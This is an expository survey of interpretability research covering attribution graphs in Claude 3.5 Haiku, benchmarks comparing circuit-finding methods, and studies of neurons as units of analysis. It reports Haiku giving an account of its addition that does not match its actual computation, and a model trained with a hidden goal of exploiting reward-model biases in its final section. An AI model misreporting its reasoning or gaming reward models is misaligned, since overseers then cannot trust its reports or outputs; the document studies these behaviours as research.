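Testing components by hand is impractical in a large model, and many of its neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, by building an approximation with more interpretable parts. They represented its computation on each prompt as an attribution graph, in these steps:

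1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feedforward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. This one had 30 million features.
2. Replace the model's feedforward neurons with these features to make a replacement model.
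3. Run both models on one prompt. Wherever their activations differ, add an error node that supplies the difference. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, but can see how much of the computation passes through them.
4. Copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
5. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The features become the points of the graph, and their contributions become its edges.
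6. Drop the points and edges with little influence, and group features with related meanings by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it as a hypothesis on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The state features are therefore a mediator. The result also supports the role proposed for these features, since the researchers could predict which city the model would name.

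Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. Some of the checks were still uninformative, because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, which forces any direct effects on features before that layer to match the graph. But they relied mainly on changes in Haiku's output, which don't have to match the graph.

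### Planning a rhyme

In one case study, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

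When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". Suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" at the line break also changed the last word, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted "like", which leads towards a comparison, and suppressing them replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

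The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This shows that later steps can use a word placed at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features is better evidence about how Haiku normally works, because Haiku had activated those features itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the lines. The graph also does not explain why attention heads at the end of the line retrieve information from the line break, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

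*What's the plan?* (2026) found planning circuits in other language models that resemble the one Lindsey and colleagues described in Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, so other researchers can test the method.

### What is 36 + 59?

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by running two calculations in parallel. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit:

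- **Estimate:** features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The estimate of 92 and the last digit 5 together give 95, because the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, seven away from the estimate. The model gets the 5 from 6 and 9 as if it were looking up their sum in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

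When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation differs from the method the model used because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe how people add.

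This is good evidence that Haiku's account did not describe the process that produced its answer. It does not prove that the model never carries a 1, because an error node could contain a step that the transcoder did not represent.

The graph's predictions held in quite different texts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. The researchers don't know how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add.

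Other models may add differently. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers. The model seems to use the same module for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, such as finding that six months after August is February. This method is closer to the small network's use of circles than to the way people add by carrying digits.

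### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and believe even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method can miss steps. Haiku uses many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features for "opposite" seem to work partly by changing what attention heads attend to, an important effect that the graph can't show because it holds attention fixed. The graph can also contain steps that don't exist in the original model, since the replacement model may compute the same activations in a different way.

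Some interventions also required unnaturally strong activations. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and set those for "synonym" to six times their normal strength, though the change began to work at about four times. Ordinary text may never produce activations this strong, so the result is weaker evidence than a swap at normal strength would be.

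Lindsey and colleagues report that when a graph makes sense, a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. They present the method chiefly as a way to generate hypotheses, particularly ones that nobody would have thought to test.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Case studies chosen because they succeeded can't show which methods work best. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on fixed tasks and prompt pairs, including indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

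One track of the benchmark is about finding circuits. A circuit C scores

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. Researchers sometimes want the components that help with a task, and sometimes all those that affect it, including harmful ones. A circuit that omits the harmful ones may score above 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures. One rewards high scores, and the other measures the distance from 1. Both average over circuits of many sizes, so a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size.

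A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients (EAP-IG) did best overall. Its average distance from 1 for IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the model, compared with about 0.7 for randomly chosen circuits. It did worse on difficult school science questions, the task most like ordinary use of a language model. The distance there was 0.22, even though Llama 3.1 8B answered 79% of the questions correctly.

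EAP-IG sometimes beat exact patching of every connection, the method it approximates. On IOI in the small model Qwen 2.5, exact patching was 0.49 from a perfect score and EAP-IG was 0.02 from one. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss interactions between them.

The other track is about finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the right answer's position in the list and then looks up its letter. The benchmark has pairs of questions in which the right answers differ in both position and letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the first question and second in the second, and the two questions use different letters for their options. If a researcher copies only the position variable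 from the second question into the model's run on the first, the model should output the letter of the first question's second option. If the researcher copies the letter variable instead, the model should output the letter of the second question's right answer.

The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in the best layer, as a percentage. "Neurons" here means single numbers in any activation vector.

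| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colours, Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Position of the answer, easier science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a named city, Gemma 2 2B | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Whether to carry a 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

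Distributed alignment search did best in most tests, as expected, since it trains its directions to fit the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, and often worse. This is disappointing, because autoencoders are meant to find more natural units than neurons. But the tests used variables that the researchers had chosen in advance, so autoencoders might still help discover variables that nobody had proposed.

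The results for carrying a 1 were weak in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a variable for the carry, or may encode it non-linearly. The lack of a carry variable would fit what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes teams' attempts to improve on these results. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did removing components whose effects were unstable. In the track for variables, non-linear methods improved results substantially. These gains may not mean that the methods found the algorithm the network uses, because a flexible enough non-linear map can also fit one it does not use.

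### Neurons reconsidered

For several years, many researchers considered the neurons inside feedforward layers unsuitable for study, even though they are the most obvious parts of a network to examine. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and hoped to undo it with sparse autoencoders.

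Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of feedforward neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also have the advantage of belonging to the original network, so they leave no error for researchers to account for.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unclear. Many responses that seem unrelated turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The percentages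 come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

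In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the researchers' other test is more informative. They replaced a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron's activity.

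*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss within the same 2.9% margin. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has many more neurons.

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear function, explaining a single word of a model's output may involve a very large number of neurons. Researchers still have to work out how those neurons act together, which becomes harder as the number grows.

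Neurons can be useful even when we don't fully understand how they are organised. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

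### From sums to open-ended behaviour

The most complete explanations are of tasks with a clear right answer and at least one known method of solving them. Researchers can recognise a sum of angles, or the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because they understand the mathematics and the geography. They can also write a second prompt that changes one thing, such as the city, and predict exactly how the answer should change. Rhyme planning surprised researchers, but its result, the last word of a line, was also easy to measure.

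It may be hard to explain mechanistically why a model gives someone bad career advice. There may be no single right answer, no obvious algorithm, and no second prompt that changes only the relevant factor. The advice is also hundreds of tokens long, and each attribution graph explains the choice of only one token.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to this kind of case with a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate. When asked in one word for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases promoted this answer only weakly, and paths that began with ordinary features for herbs and cooking contributed more. Yet suppressing the bias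 features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

Both the hidden goal and an ingrained habit of recommending chocolate seem to have contributed. The researchers knew about the goal in advance, chose a question that would expose it, and needed only a one-word answer. An investigator looking for an unknown goal would have none of these advantages. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

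In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had done a year earlier. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know why.

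Recent work on such models often describes them at a coarser level than circuits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a limited set of internal representations that a model can report and use flexibly in its reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. The paper's technique identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if they never appear in its output. If suppressing one of these concepts changes the model's behaviour, investigators have found a mediator of that behaviour, but not its mechanism. They can learn this from a single long episode without tracing every neuron involved.
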